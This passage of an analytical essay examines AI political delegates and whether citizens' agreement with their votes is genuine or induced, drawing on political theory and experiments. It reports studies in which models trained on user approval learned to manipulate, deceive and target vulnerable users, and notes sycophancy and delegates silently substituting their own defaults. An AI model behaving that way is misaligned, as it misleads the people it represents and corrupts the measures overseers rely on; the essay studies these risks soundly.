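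The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a classifier could often confuse moderate with severe and still meet that standard. The rates also do not apply directly to delegates. Most people use Claude for tasks such as programming, where moral questions seldom arise, while a political delegate constantly deals with value judgements, and the citizens it represents have agreed in advance to let it speak for them. Sharma and colleagues do not regard such deference as harmful if the resulting judgements and actions fit the person's values.

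### Answering before seeing the advice

Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation can make them check it more carefully. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. If Ana had first written down that she opposed the rule, she would have more easily noticed that the delegate's yes was a mistake. Her written answer could also serve as a measure of her view if the delegate never saw it.

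Answering a question themselves first only partly protects people from a delegate's mistakes. The physicians gave up more than a third of their correct answers when the model's advice was wrong, and people in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment changed almost a third of their answers when the network's answer differed. In Lund, people had answered every question themselves and still missed many of the reversals, so a first answer may help little unless it stays visible beside the delegate's vote.

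The order of opinions may matter less in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or gave a second opinion. But a trial that measures accuracy can count influence as a benefit, because a doctor who moves towards a good AI's opinion usually gets closer to the correct diagnosis, whereas a citizen who moves towards her delegate's opinion does not necessarily get closer to her own view.

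Incentives for accuracy have a modest effect. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them before every question, participants asked the AI for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions, down from 5.3). Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 28% scored by people who had neither AI nor payment. Shaw and Nave also found that incentives did not eliminate the harm from faulty advice. Incentives are harder to design for a citizen represented by a delegate, because nobody but the citizen knows which answer to reward. Warnings look no more promising, since they failed to protect people from biased writing assistants.

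Answering first also helps least on questions like Ana's. If someone had asked her about AI tutors before she saw the vote, she might have said she didn't know. The delegate's yes would not have contradicted that answer, so she would have had no mismatch to notice.

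## Does tuning a delegate on approval reward it for changing its user's mind?

So far, a delegate's influence on its citizen has been a side effect. Ana's delegate had to explain its vote on AI tutors, and she found the explanation convincing, but nobody had trained the delegate to convince her. Now suppose citizens give each vote a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after reading the reasons, and a developer trains the delegate to earn more thumbs-up. Training then strengthens whatever earned approval, and one way to earn it is to persuade citizens to agree with the vote.

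### Two ways to raise the same score

Suppose a thumbs-up simply means that the citizen agrees with the vote after exposure. Training then raises the agreement score from the earlier model:

A = f(1 − d) + (1 − f)c

With f = 0.62, c = 0.30 and d = 0.05, the score is 0.703. A delegate could raise it to 0.753 either by getting to know its citizens better, which would raise f to 0.697, or by voting exactly as before but writing more persuasive explanations, which would raise c to 0.432. Because the reward is the same in both cases, training does not favor better votes over better persuasion.

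An extra point of f adds 0.65 of a point to the score, as shown earlier, while an extra point of c adds only 0.38 of a point, the value of 1 − f. Learning the user's views therefore improves the score more, where the delegate can do it. On a question like Ana's, the profile contains little to learn from, so f can hardly rise above what a guess based on similar people would achieve. Persuasion is then the main way left to improve the score. Each extra point of c also adds more on such questions, because 1 − f is larger when the delegate guesses badly.

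A delegate's score can rise a long way even if the delegate knows nothing about the user. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* fixed the initial agreement between people and the AI at 50.0% for its opinion questions. After people read the AI's answer, agreement rose to 65.2%.

Watching citizens for longer may not reveal which route a delegate took. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them, such as by mistaking a failure for a success. They proved that an unbiased user whose options really had those results would make the same pattern of choices, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them. The proof covers distortions that don't depend on what the user believes, and the model contains no delegate. An observer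 could identify a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already think, by making an option fail many times in a row and seeing who still chose it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A delegate's vote predicts what its citizen would say, and the citizen reads that vote. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

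Let m be a predictor, D(m) the distribution of outcomes z once m is in use, and loss(z; m) the error of m on an outcome. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties:

- A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each predictor faces the outcomes it would itself bring about: m* = argmin over m of E[loss(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m).
- A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would fit the outcomes it has brought about any better: m′ = argmin over m of E[loss(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m′).

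Ana's delegate can vote yes or no. Suppose that without a delegate she would say yes with probability 0.45, so no is the better guess. The case for telling parents is easy to make in two lines, while the case against takes longer, so a yes vote would convert her with probability 0.25 if she disagreed, and a no vote with probability 0.05. These two probabilities are the ends of the plausible range for a short email. Either vote has a reversal rate of 0.05.

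| Delegate's vote | Agreement without exposure | Agreement after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.565 |
| No | 0.55 | 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.545 |

A yes vote is performatively optimal, even though it would probably be the wrong vote for Ana if she had never seen it. Both votes are performatively stable, because Ana will probably agree with whichever vote she reads, and a developer who refits the delegate to her answer will then keep that vote. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability in similar terms, as a predictor that its own data cannot refute. Which vote is optimal, and whether each is stable, depends on how persuasive the votes are. If each had a 0.25 probability of converting her, no would be optimal (0.635 against 0.565), though both would still be stable. If that probability were only 0.05,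 yes would no longer be stable, because she would probably still say no after reading it.

Performative optimality can also favour pushing people towards more predictable answers. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecaster who refits after each round goes from 0.70 to 0.74 to 0.748 and settles at 0.75, where the forecast matches the coin's bias. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.83, at which the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. That forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than offsets the error. Approval training could similarly favour a delegate that gives undecided citizens firm views.

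Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point near the optimum if the loss has a suitable shape and outcomes respond only weakly to predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example without such conditions, in which retraining converges on the predictor with the highest error on the outcomes it induces. Even the optimum would be the wrong target for a delegate, because it is defined by error on answers that the delegate has already influenced.

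### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers studied this incentive in recommender systems before language models. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed with the content they saw. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over a series of choices. A third also learned over the series, but was trained to give equal weight to users' current preferences, their initial ones and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table scores the content users chose by each of these three sets of preferences.

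| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column resembles agreement after exposure, and the other two are closer to blind fidelity. The long-term recommender scored best on the first column and worst on the other two. This shows that the incentive can produce this result, but it is little evidence of how often it does, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting preferences would be rewarded.

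Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this question in language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the opinion their wording implied, however extreme. In another setting, the model came to influence what users decided. These users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, and those who did it rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead, although Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

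In a third setting, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it advised everyone else normally. A delegate that did this would barely change its average fidelity score. Even if a delegate with an f of 0.62 changed the minds of everyone who disagreed with it among 2% of users, its score would rise by less than one percentage point (0.02 × 0.38 = 0.0076).

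Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data did little to reduce it, even when that data made up 75% of the training mix, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. After this filtering, in a setting where bookings failed, the trained model stopped lying about the failure and talked users out of booking instead. These models are now old, and no real person gave the ratings.

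### What real people's approval rewards

The clearest evidence from real users concerns models that move towards the user's views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) found that the 1,000 participants in its experiment consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, in preference data Anthropic collected for training, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. It also reports conflicting evidence on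 whether models are already sycophantic before such training, so approval may not be the only cause.

For a delegate, some of this is harmless. If Ana has a settled view and the delegate adopts it, f goes up without anyone changing her mind. But she has no view on AI tutors, so the delegate has to guess. Its agreement with her on other topics could make that guess more convincing, since participants in Eder and colleagues' study found assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy and more persuasive.

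There is less evidence from real people that approval training makes models better at changing minds. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on political views.

Tuning on approval can also reward qualities unrelated to agreement. In the budget study by Anthis and colleagues, people whose agents argued less cooperatively for them were more inclined to prefer being represented by an agent to joining the discussion themselves. Training on such ratings could produce delegates more combative than the people they represent.

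### What could training reward instead?

Approval after exposure counts only the preferences a citizen has at the end. A developer could instead count her earlier preferences, or those she would have had without the delegate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight such choices. It adapts the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. The function that determines those rewards is normally fixed, but here it depends on the person's current state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. The agent influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. The distinction between genuine and induced agreement depends on the same kind of comparison.

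Their main example has two possible sets of preferences and adapts easily to Ana. Each month, her delegate can either campaign for disclosure rules and send her the case for them, or do nothing. Under her original preferences, she values a month of campaigning at −1. Reading the case gives her new preferences, under which she values campaigning at +1. A month of inaction is worth 0 under both sets and returns her to her original preferences.

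Three months of campaigning are worth −3 by her original preferences and +3 by her new ones. If she judges each month by the preferences she has when it begins, the total is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. The best plan therefore depends on which preferences we use to judge the plans.

| What training maximises | Best three-month plan | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: each month judged by her preferences at the time | Campaign (+1) | Rewards influence if later gains exceed the initial cost |
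| Final reward: every month judged by her last preferences | Campaign (+3) | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward: every month judged by her first preferences | Do nothing | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward: judged by the preferences she would have had without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on improving those preferences, and can still permit influence |
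| Constrained real-time reward: only plans that leave her preferences as they would have been | Do nothing | May rule out almost every useful action |
| Myopic reward: only the current month counts | Do nothing | Overlooks long-term costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward: judged by one set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD: an efficient plan that no set of preferences ranks below inaction | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

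Judging an assistant by its user's initial preferences does not always prevent it from influencing them either. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet, which changes what he wants.

Thumbs-up ratings after an explanation come closest to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues say the same of standard training on human feedback, because people judge a response after reading it. Under final reward, campaigning earns more than not campaigning from the first month (+1 against 0). Under real-time reward, it only breaks even after two months, so a shorter planning horizon would remove the incentive in this example. But a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence.

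Inaction is the best choice here under most of the objectives, which seems right if the delegate's case is one-sided. But if the case contains facts that Ana would have wanted to know, the numbers stay the same and inaction keeps her uninformed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either judge which influence is acceptable or build systems so cautious that they may do very little. Caution is less of a problem for a delegate than for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. A delegate only has to vote as its citizen would, so her initial preferences are a more natural standard, as long as she can still revise them.

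### Delegates without approval training

A developer can avoid rewarding the delegate for persuasion by editing only its profile and never training it on approval. The delegates built by Low and colleagues, the Stanford class, and Anthis and colleagues all appear to work this way, since none of these groups reports training a model on citizens' approval. Gudiño-Rosero trained models, but on choices people had made without a delegate, so the models could not have improved their scores by persuading anyone. Some Habermolt users run their own agents, which may be different.

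*UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method between the two kinds, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged but personalises its answers using the user's reactions to earlier ones. It assumes that people's feedback, on average, steers the model towards a response they would like better. A citizen whom the delegate had persuaded would not object, so the method would not correct the persuasion.

Even if developers edit only the profile, the delegate can still influence its user as a side effect, and the profile can absorb answers that the delegate induced. The underlying model has usually also been trained on human preferences before it gets a profile. Developers can also bring the incentive back when they choose between designs. Suppose a platform tries ten styles of explanation and keeps the one that earns the most approval. The style does not affect the votes, so all ten have the same f, and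 lasting differences in agreement can come only from c and d. The platform would have selected the most persuasive style without training anything.

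## When is an agreement that the delegate brought about still the citizen's own?

A developer who wants a delegate to influence its citizen only in acceptable ways has to know which ways are acceptable. Philosophers and political theorists have long disputed what makes a preference someone's own, mostly when considering the influence of politicians or upbringing.

The causal question is whether Ana would have said yes if she had never seen her delegate's vote. The separate, normative question is whether her yes should count as her own view, so that the organisers may record it and the delegate may act on it. Suppose a neighbour's false story about AI tutors had already persuaded Ana to support the rule. Her agreement with the delegate would be genuine, because the delegate did not cause it, but it would rest on a falsehood. If the delegate instead persuaded her with a careful trial from schools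 that had adopted the rule, her agreement would be induced, but most people would still call the view hers.

From here on, we assume that Ana would have said no if the organisers had asked her before the vote. Her yes is therefore induced, and only the normative question remains open.

### Only the earlier view binds the delegate

The strictest answer is that a delegate may act only on what its citizen thought before exposure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines delegates as representatives who simply follow the expressed preferences of their constituents. A delegate that brings about a preference and then follows it has reversed the order. If Ana's later yes could authorise the earlier vote, her delegate could vote as it liked and obtain permission afterwards by explaining itself well. On this mandate view, her yes came too late to be an instruction,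 though it may be sincere and well founded.

The law of agency is more lenient, since it lets people ratify an act their agent had no authority to perform. But ratification generally binds them only if they knew the material facts, and Ana doesn't know that her delegate was guessing.

The mandate view runs into trouble because people often have no earlier view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides between interviews for no apparent reason. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers fitted a model in which a minority never changed their minds and everyone else in effect picked a side at random each time. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. If the no that Ana would have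 given was a non-attitude, the mandate view lets a random answer overrule a yes that she has at least thought about.

John Zaller offered a less bleak explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Ana might say yes after reading about a child who hid his distress from his parents and no after reading about a company that sold pupils' data. Both answers would draw on things she really cares about, but the delegate would then have to be faithful to a range of possible answers instead of a single one.

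Defenders of the mandate view can accept all of this. They can say that if Ana had no view, she gave no mandate, and her delegate should have abstained or asked her. This reply is consistent, but it makes delegates less useful, because people want them largely for questions they have no time to consider. It also requires a profile that records how settled each view is, since a recorded "yes" could reflect either a firm conviction or an arbitrary choice.

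### A better-informed view

Deliberative democrats give a person's first answer no special authority. Jürgen Habermas argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where only the better argument carries weight. On this view, an opinion gains authority by surviving objections, so it would be odd to hold Ana to a "no" she had never examined.

James Fishkin, a political scientist, turned the idea into a procedure called deliberative polling. A random sample of citizens answer a survey, read a briefing that sets out competing arguments, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the same survey again. Fishkin treats the second set of answers as the better guide to what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider the matter, whereas a mandate theorist would have to prefer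 the first.

The change counts as the citizen's own only if the conditions are fair. Fishkin asks for accurate information, for each side to answer the other's arguments, and for people to weigh arguments on their merits regardless of who makes them. The email Ana read failed the second condition because nobody answered the delegate's argument. It may also have failed the third, if she accepted the argument partly because it came from a system that is supposed to know her.

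Critics can object that even if the delegate gives Ana both sides, someone has to decide what a balanced account is, and here the system that cast the vote would also write the briefing. A summary can name both sides and still give one of them the better arguments. Ana could not rely on her own impression to detect this, since most users of the one-sided writing assistants did not notice the bias. Fishkin replies that the organisers of deliberative polls ask people from opposing camps to check the briefing before participants read it. That could work for a national consultation on AI tutors, but it would be much harder on a platform where anyone can open a new question and delegates answer it within days.

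### Preferences that representation helps to form

Constructivists about representation think it is a mistake to search for an untouched preference. Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022) introduces the political theorist Lisa Disch's argument about what she calls the bedrock norm, the nearly universal belief that representatives should respond to what their constituents want. This norm assumes that citizens "form and fix their preferences" before they have anything to do with political institutions.

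Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, describes researchers who expect representatives to respond to citizens' preferences, find that those preferences depend on context, and conclude that citizens are not competent enough for democracy. Disch would instead change the expectation. If representation always helps to form preferences, influence alone is not a fault. Disch judges representation by its reflexivity, roughly whether the people represented can notice and challenge how others represent them.

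*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) breaks the process down further. Someone claims to an audience that a representative stands for a certain picture of the people represented. In Ana's case, the platform presents the delegate as standing for a mother who wants to know what her child confides. This picture draws on the real Ana, but another delegate could have drawn on the same interview to present a woman who distrusts technology companies and does not want their products reporting on children. Saward writes that representatives have to "read in" interests more than they "read off" them.

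If people accept a representative's picture of them, they have a reason to accept the representative who fits it. A delegate's wrong guess could therefore strengthen its position, because a citizen who comes to see herself as the delegate described her will find that it represents her well. Saward thinks people can always challenge a claim, for example by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" In his example of a failed claim, the Conservatives portrayed British voters in 2005 as deeply concerned about immigration, and the election result did not bear this out. But he also warns that claims can silence people, because a representative who speaks in their place can make their absence seem normal.

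An obvious objection to constructivism is that it cannot identify misrepresentation. If representing people creates their preferences, a delegate that talks Ana into its position has represented her perfectly. Saward, in *Making Representations*, replies that a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Whether the delegate's claim to represent Ana is legitimate then depends mostly on what those conditions are. If they include hearing rival claims and being free to object, the constructivist position is close to that of the deliberative democrats.

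The theory also fits groups better than individuals. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* traces it back to Thomas Hobbes, who claimed that a people exists only when a sovereign represents it. Workers may need someone to speak for them as a class before they can hold views as members of it. But Ana exists without her delegate, and the organisers can ask her opinion before it votes. Friends, newspapers and the wording of the question will strongly influence her answer, but the delegate will not have influenced it, which is all a fidelity check requires.

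### Education and manipulation

Even if some influence is unavoidable, citizens need a way to recognise the wrong kind. In the 2022 Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, Disch describes how people usually distinguish leadership from manipulation. They think a leader finds people who are already troubled by something and helps them name the problem or solve it. Ana wanted to hear from teachers, but nothing about AI tutors troubled her until her delegate gave her a position on them.

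In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge distinguishes promissory representation, in which voters judge politicians by their campaign promises, from anticipatory representation, in which politicians try to please voters at the next election. Politicians of the second kind have the time and the motive to change what voters will want by then. Mansbridge counts their influence as education if it works through arguments on the merits and serves the voters' interests, and as manipulation if it works by deception and against those interests. A delegate trained on approval is in much the same position as these politicians, because its reward depends on what the citizen thinks after reading its explanation.

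Ana's email is hard to place on either side of this line. Its argument was true and relevant, but it left out the consideration most likely to change her mind. Nobody has established whether the rule would be good for her and her daughter, so we can't tell whether the email served her interests. Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book shaped the modern debate about representation, faced the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she made objective interests central to judging representatives but never adequately explained how to identify them.

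Mansbridge also argues that the standards for anticipatory representation should apply to the whole political system, not just to one politician and one voter. One-sided arguments do less harm if opponents and journalists answer them, but the delegate's email may be the only argument about AI tutors that Ana reads.

### Would she disown the preference?

Another approach is to look at the history of a preference. The philosopher John Christman has argued since the early 1990s that a preference is someone's own if she would not reject it on learning how it arose. She must also reflect soundly, which she can't do if she is deceiving herself or if the influence that produced the preference has damaged her ability to reflect.

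To apply this to Ana, someone would have to tell her that her delegate was guessing and that she adopted its guess. The view is hers if she still thinks the argument is a good one, but not if she feels that the delegate put words in her mouth. This approach is attractive for a system meant to represent her because Ana makes the judgment herself, and nobody has to decide what is in her interest.

Ana's reasons alone would not settle the matter. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has shifted to fit what is available without the person noticing. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less. By the time Ana reads the email, the delegate has voted. Correcting the vote would take effort and might change nothing, whereas coming to like it would take no effort.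 Sourness is a good reason to leave grapes alone, and Ana could likewise give sensible reasons for a view she adopted because it was convenient. Ruan (2026) raises a similar worry about markets in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, arguing that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of what is good for them.

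The main objection to Christman is that Ana has to judge the influence with a mind that the influence has already changed. After a year of explanations that favour disclosure, she might look back and approve of them because she now values disclosure. Christman answers by requiring that her reflection be sound, but this is hard to verify from outside. Soundness is probably a matter of degree. One email is unlikely to affect how Ana reflects on her own opinions, so her verdict on it deserves more weight than her verdict on a delegate that has advised her for years.

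### Acceptance produced by the power it supports

The philosopher Bernard Williams was concerned with governments whose subjects accept them only because the government taught them to. Under his critical theory principle, in essays published in 2005, accepting a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced the acceptance. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he proposed asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. This test is close to Christman's question, but the critical theory principle also requires asking whose power the acceptance supports.

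Ana's yes supports both the rule on AI tutors and the delegate itself, because the organisers count the match as a reason to let the delegate vote without consulting her. The delegate has no stake in the rule, so the principle does not obviously disqualify her yes as a view about AI tutors. But the principle does disqualify it as a justification for the delegate's authority, because the delegate produced the agreement.

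The distinction would disappear if the power behind the delegate had a stake in the rule. Suppose the company that makes the underlying model also sells AI tutors, and that the delegate had voted against the rule and brought Ana round. The company's product would then have led her to accept the company's freedom from regulation. This could easily happen with delegates that vote on rules for AI, since nearly all run on models from companies those rules would affect.

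Critics can reply that a delegate coerces nobody, since Ana can edit the opinion, ignore the email or close her account. They can also reply that almost every institution encourages people to accept it, as schools do when they teach children about democracy, so a strict reading of the principle would disqualify most of the consent that any government has. Bernard Williams's test answers the second point, because people would still believe much of what they learned at school after finding out why the school taught it. The first point has more force, because a delegate's power is small compared with a state's, but the organisers count its vote under Ana's name whether or not she has read it. The principle's effect is also limited, since disqualifying her acceptance removes one piece of evidence for the delegate but does not show that the delegate or the rule is bad.

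### Three versions of Ana's case

The five views are easiest to compare if only the content of the email changes. In each version, Ana would have said no beforehand, her delegate votes yes, and she says yes a week later.

- **Both sides:** The email explains that parents cannot help with problems they do not know about. It also explains that a child who expects the tutor to report to parents may confide in nobody. Both arguments are sound, and Ana weighs them.
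- **One side:** The email contains only the first argument.
- **No reasons:** The email reports the vote and nothing else.

The table shows whether her yes counts as her own view.

| View | Both sides | One side | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | No | No | No |
| Deliberative | Yes | Not until she has weighed the other side | No |
| Constructivist | Yes, if she can challenge the vote | Only if rival claims also reach her | Doubtful, as she has little to challenge |
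| Historical (Christman, Elster) | Yes, unless she would disown it | Depends on how she reacts to what the email left out | Probably not, unless she chose to defer |
| Critical theory principle | On the rule, yes; on the delegate's authority, no | On the rule, if it would survive her learning its origin; on the delegate's authority, no | On the rule, doubtful; on the delegate's authority, no |

If the citizen has weighed both sides, four of the five views accept her agreement as her own, at least as an opinion about the rule. Even a mandate theorist could treat it as a new instruction for later votes, though not as permission for the vote already cast.

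Hardly anyone accepts an agreement as the citizen's own when the delegate gave no reasons. The legislators' shorter letters suggest that this case is realistic. The answer might be different if Ana had knowingly decided to follow her delegate on questions she has no time for, as many voters follow a party they trust. But those voters rely on the party's judgement about the issue, while Ana would be relying on a guess about her own views.

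The views disagree most about the one-sided email, which is the ordinary case. It is most reasonable to treat Ana's yes as provisional, because it is what she currently thinks but she has not yet faced the argument that might change it. Recording it as settled would be a mistake on every view except perhaps the constructivist one, and even on that view it would be settled only if she had met a rival claim.

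Under any of these verdicts, Ana's new yes does not show that the delegate knew her views. A deliberative democrat may think that it is better than her old no, but the delegate still voted against the view she would have expressed at the time. Her yes can therefore go in her profile, with a note of how it arose, without counting towards the delegate's fidelity score. Organisers who keep only the final answer cannot make this distinction, and measuring it is a separate problem.

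### A representative that uses its own judgement

All of this assumes that the representative should vote as the citizen would. Edmund Burke rejected that assumption in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He said a representative owes constituents his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He also argued that it made no sense for people hundreds of miles away to settle a question before their representative had heard the debate. On this trustee view, a vote against Ana's wishes can be a good one, and her later agreement, though welcome, isn't needed to justify it.

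*From Delegates to Trustees* tested what happens when language models play each role. Its researchers had GPT-4o write 100 biographies of imaginary American voters, and chose 15 policy topics. Experts broadly agree on five of these, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, while the other ten are contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. For the delegate role, four models predicted how each voter would vote. For the trustee role, the models scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the voter in the short and long term, and a formula turned the scores into a vote:

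U = α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score)

The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. Another version scored six five-year periods and gave later periods less weight. The researchers also asked each model for its own position on every policy, without mentioning a voter, and called this position its default.

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. When asked to predict her vote on universal healthcare, Claude answered no. When asked about her interests, it scored yes at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and no at 75 and 50. If α is the weight on the short term, the trustee's totals are 70 − 15α for yes and 50 + 25α for no, so it votes yes if the long term gets more than half the weight and no if it gets less. Whoever sets α therefore decides Maria's vote, and her biography gives no value for it.

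On the contested policies, the delegates' votes matched the models' defaults 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, this rose to 72% to 83%. The increase varied widely across voters.

| Imaginary voters | Delegate matches default | Long-term trustee matches default |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
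| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustees did better on the policies where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults already matched the expert position on these policies, so a trustee that drifted towards its default would have produced the same improvement. The study's results therefore can't distinguish such drift from sound reasoning about what is good for the voter. The defaults could also be incoherent, as when GPT-4o mini supported both letting race and gender count in hiring and hiring on merit alone without regard to either.

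The models are now old, and no real voters took part, so it is unknown how accurate the delegates were or whether the trustees' votes would have served anyone's interests. The trustees also differ from Burke's. He thought a member of Parliament should pursue the interest of the whole nation, while these trustees considered the interests of one voter at a time.

Still, the results affect what a fidelity check should measure. For Republicans on contested policies, the two roles must have produced different votes at least 43% of the time, the gap between 19% and 62%. If the delegates' predictions were right, the trustees' blind fidelity would be at most 0.57. Suppose a quarter of the citizens who disagreed with their trustee came to agree with it after reading its reasons, and nobody moved the other way. Fidelity measured after they read the reasons would then be up to 0.68 (0.57 + 0.43 × 0.25),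 and some of the drift towards the model's default would look like faithful representation. The effect would be largest for the people whose views the trustee overrode most often.

A trustee therefore needs a different standard from a delegate, and a citizen has to know which one she has. *From Delegates to Trustees* argues that a system should tell users when it departs from their stated preferences for their own good. Ana's delegate gave her no such notice. It had no recorded view to follow, so it may have fallen back on the model's default. If so, it was acting as a trustee, although she had never appointed one.

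Pitkin advised judging trustees by the reasons they give when they go against their constituents' wishes. Voters can remove politicians who do this, and Burke himself gave up his Bristol seat in 1780 when he saw that he would lose it. An AI trustee would need the same kind of accountability, but giving its reasons would also expose the citizen to its influence. The more persuasive the reasons were, the less often the citizen would see a need to replace it.

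## Which tests separate genuine from induced agreement?

Whichever standard of endorsement the organisers prefer, they first have to find out whether Ana would have said yes without her delegate. They can't tell from her answer after she has heard from the delegate, because the same agreement score can result from many combinations of the delegate's knowledge of her views and its influence on them. Five tests narrow the possibilities by changing what citizens see or when they answer. Pollsters, designers of recommender systems and researchers on AI advice have already used parts of these tests.

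### Sealed answers

A citizen gives a sealed answer before exposure, and the delegate never sees it. The organisers ask the question, store the answer outside the profile, let the delegate vote and give its reasons as usual, and then ask the citizen again. The unannounced survey at Stanford used this method, except that nobody asked the students a second time. The share of votes that match the sealed answers estimates blind fidelity, f. With 1,000 citizens and an f of 0.62, the 95% interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.65.

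The second answer reveals who switched. At the rates used earlier (c = 0.30 and d = 0.05), the 1,000 citizens would divide like this:

| Sealed answer | Agree after exposure | Disagree after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the delegate's vote (620) | 589 | 31 |
| Differs from it (380) | 114 | 266 |

An ordinary fidelity check would show only that 703 citizens agree with the delegate afterwards. The sealed answers show that 114 of them switched to the delegate's side, but the delegate may not have moved them all. In the Lund experiments, participants switched sides on 11% to 13% of unaltered answers within minutes. If 12% of the 380 would have switched anyway, that accounts for 46 of the 114, and the delegate moved the other 68.

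Recommender systems have a similar problem, because they learn from ratings that their own predictions may have influenced. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) tested this on the film site MovieLens and found that users tended to shift their ratings towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. According to University of Michigan lecture slides on the study, people who rated a film again repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the site displayed an accurate prediction. A delegate could likewise make its citizen look more consistent than she is. Organisers who want to normalise a fidelity score by self-consistency should therefore measure both fidelity and self-consistency in citizens who have not seen the delegate's predictions.

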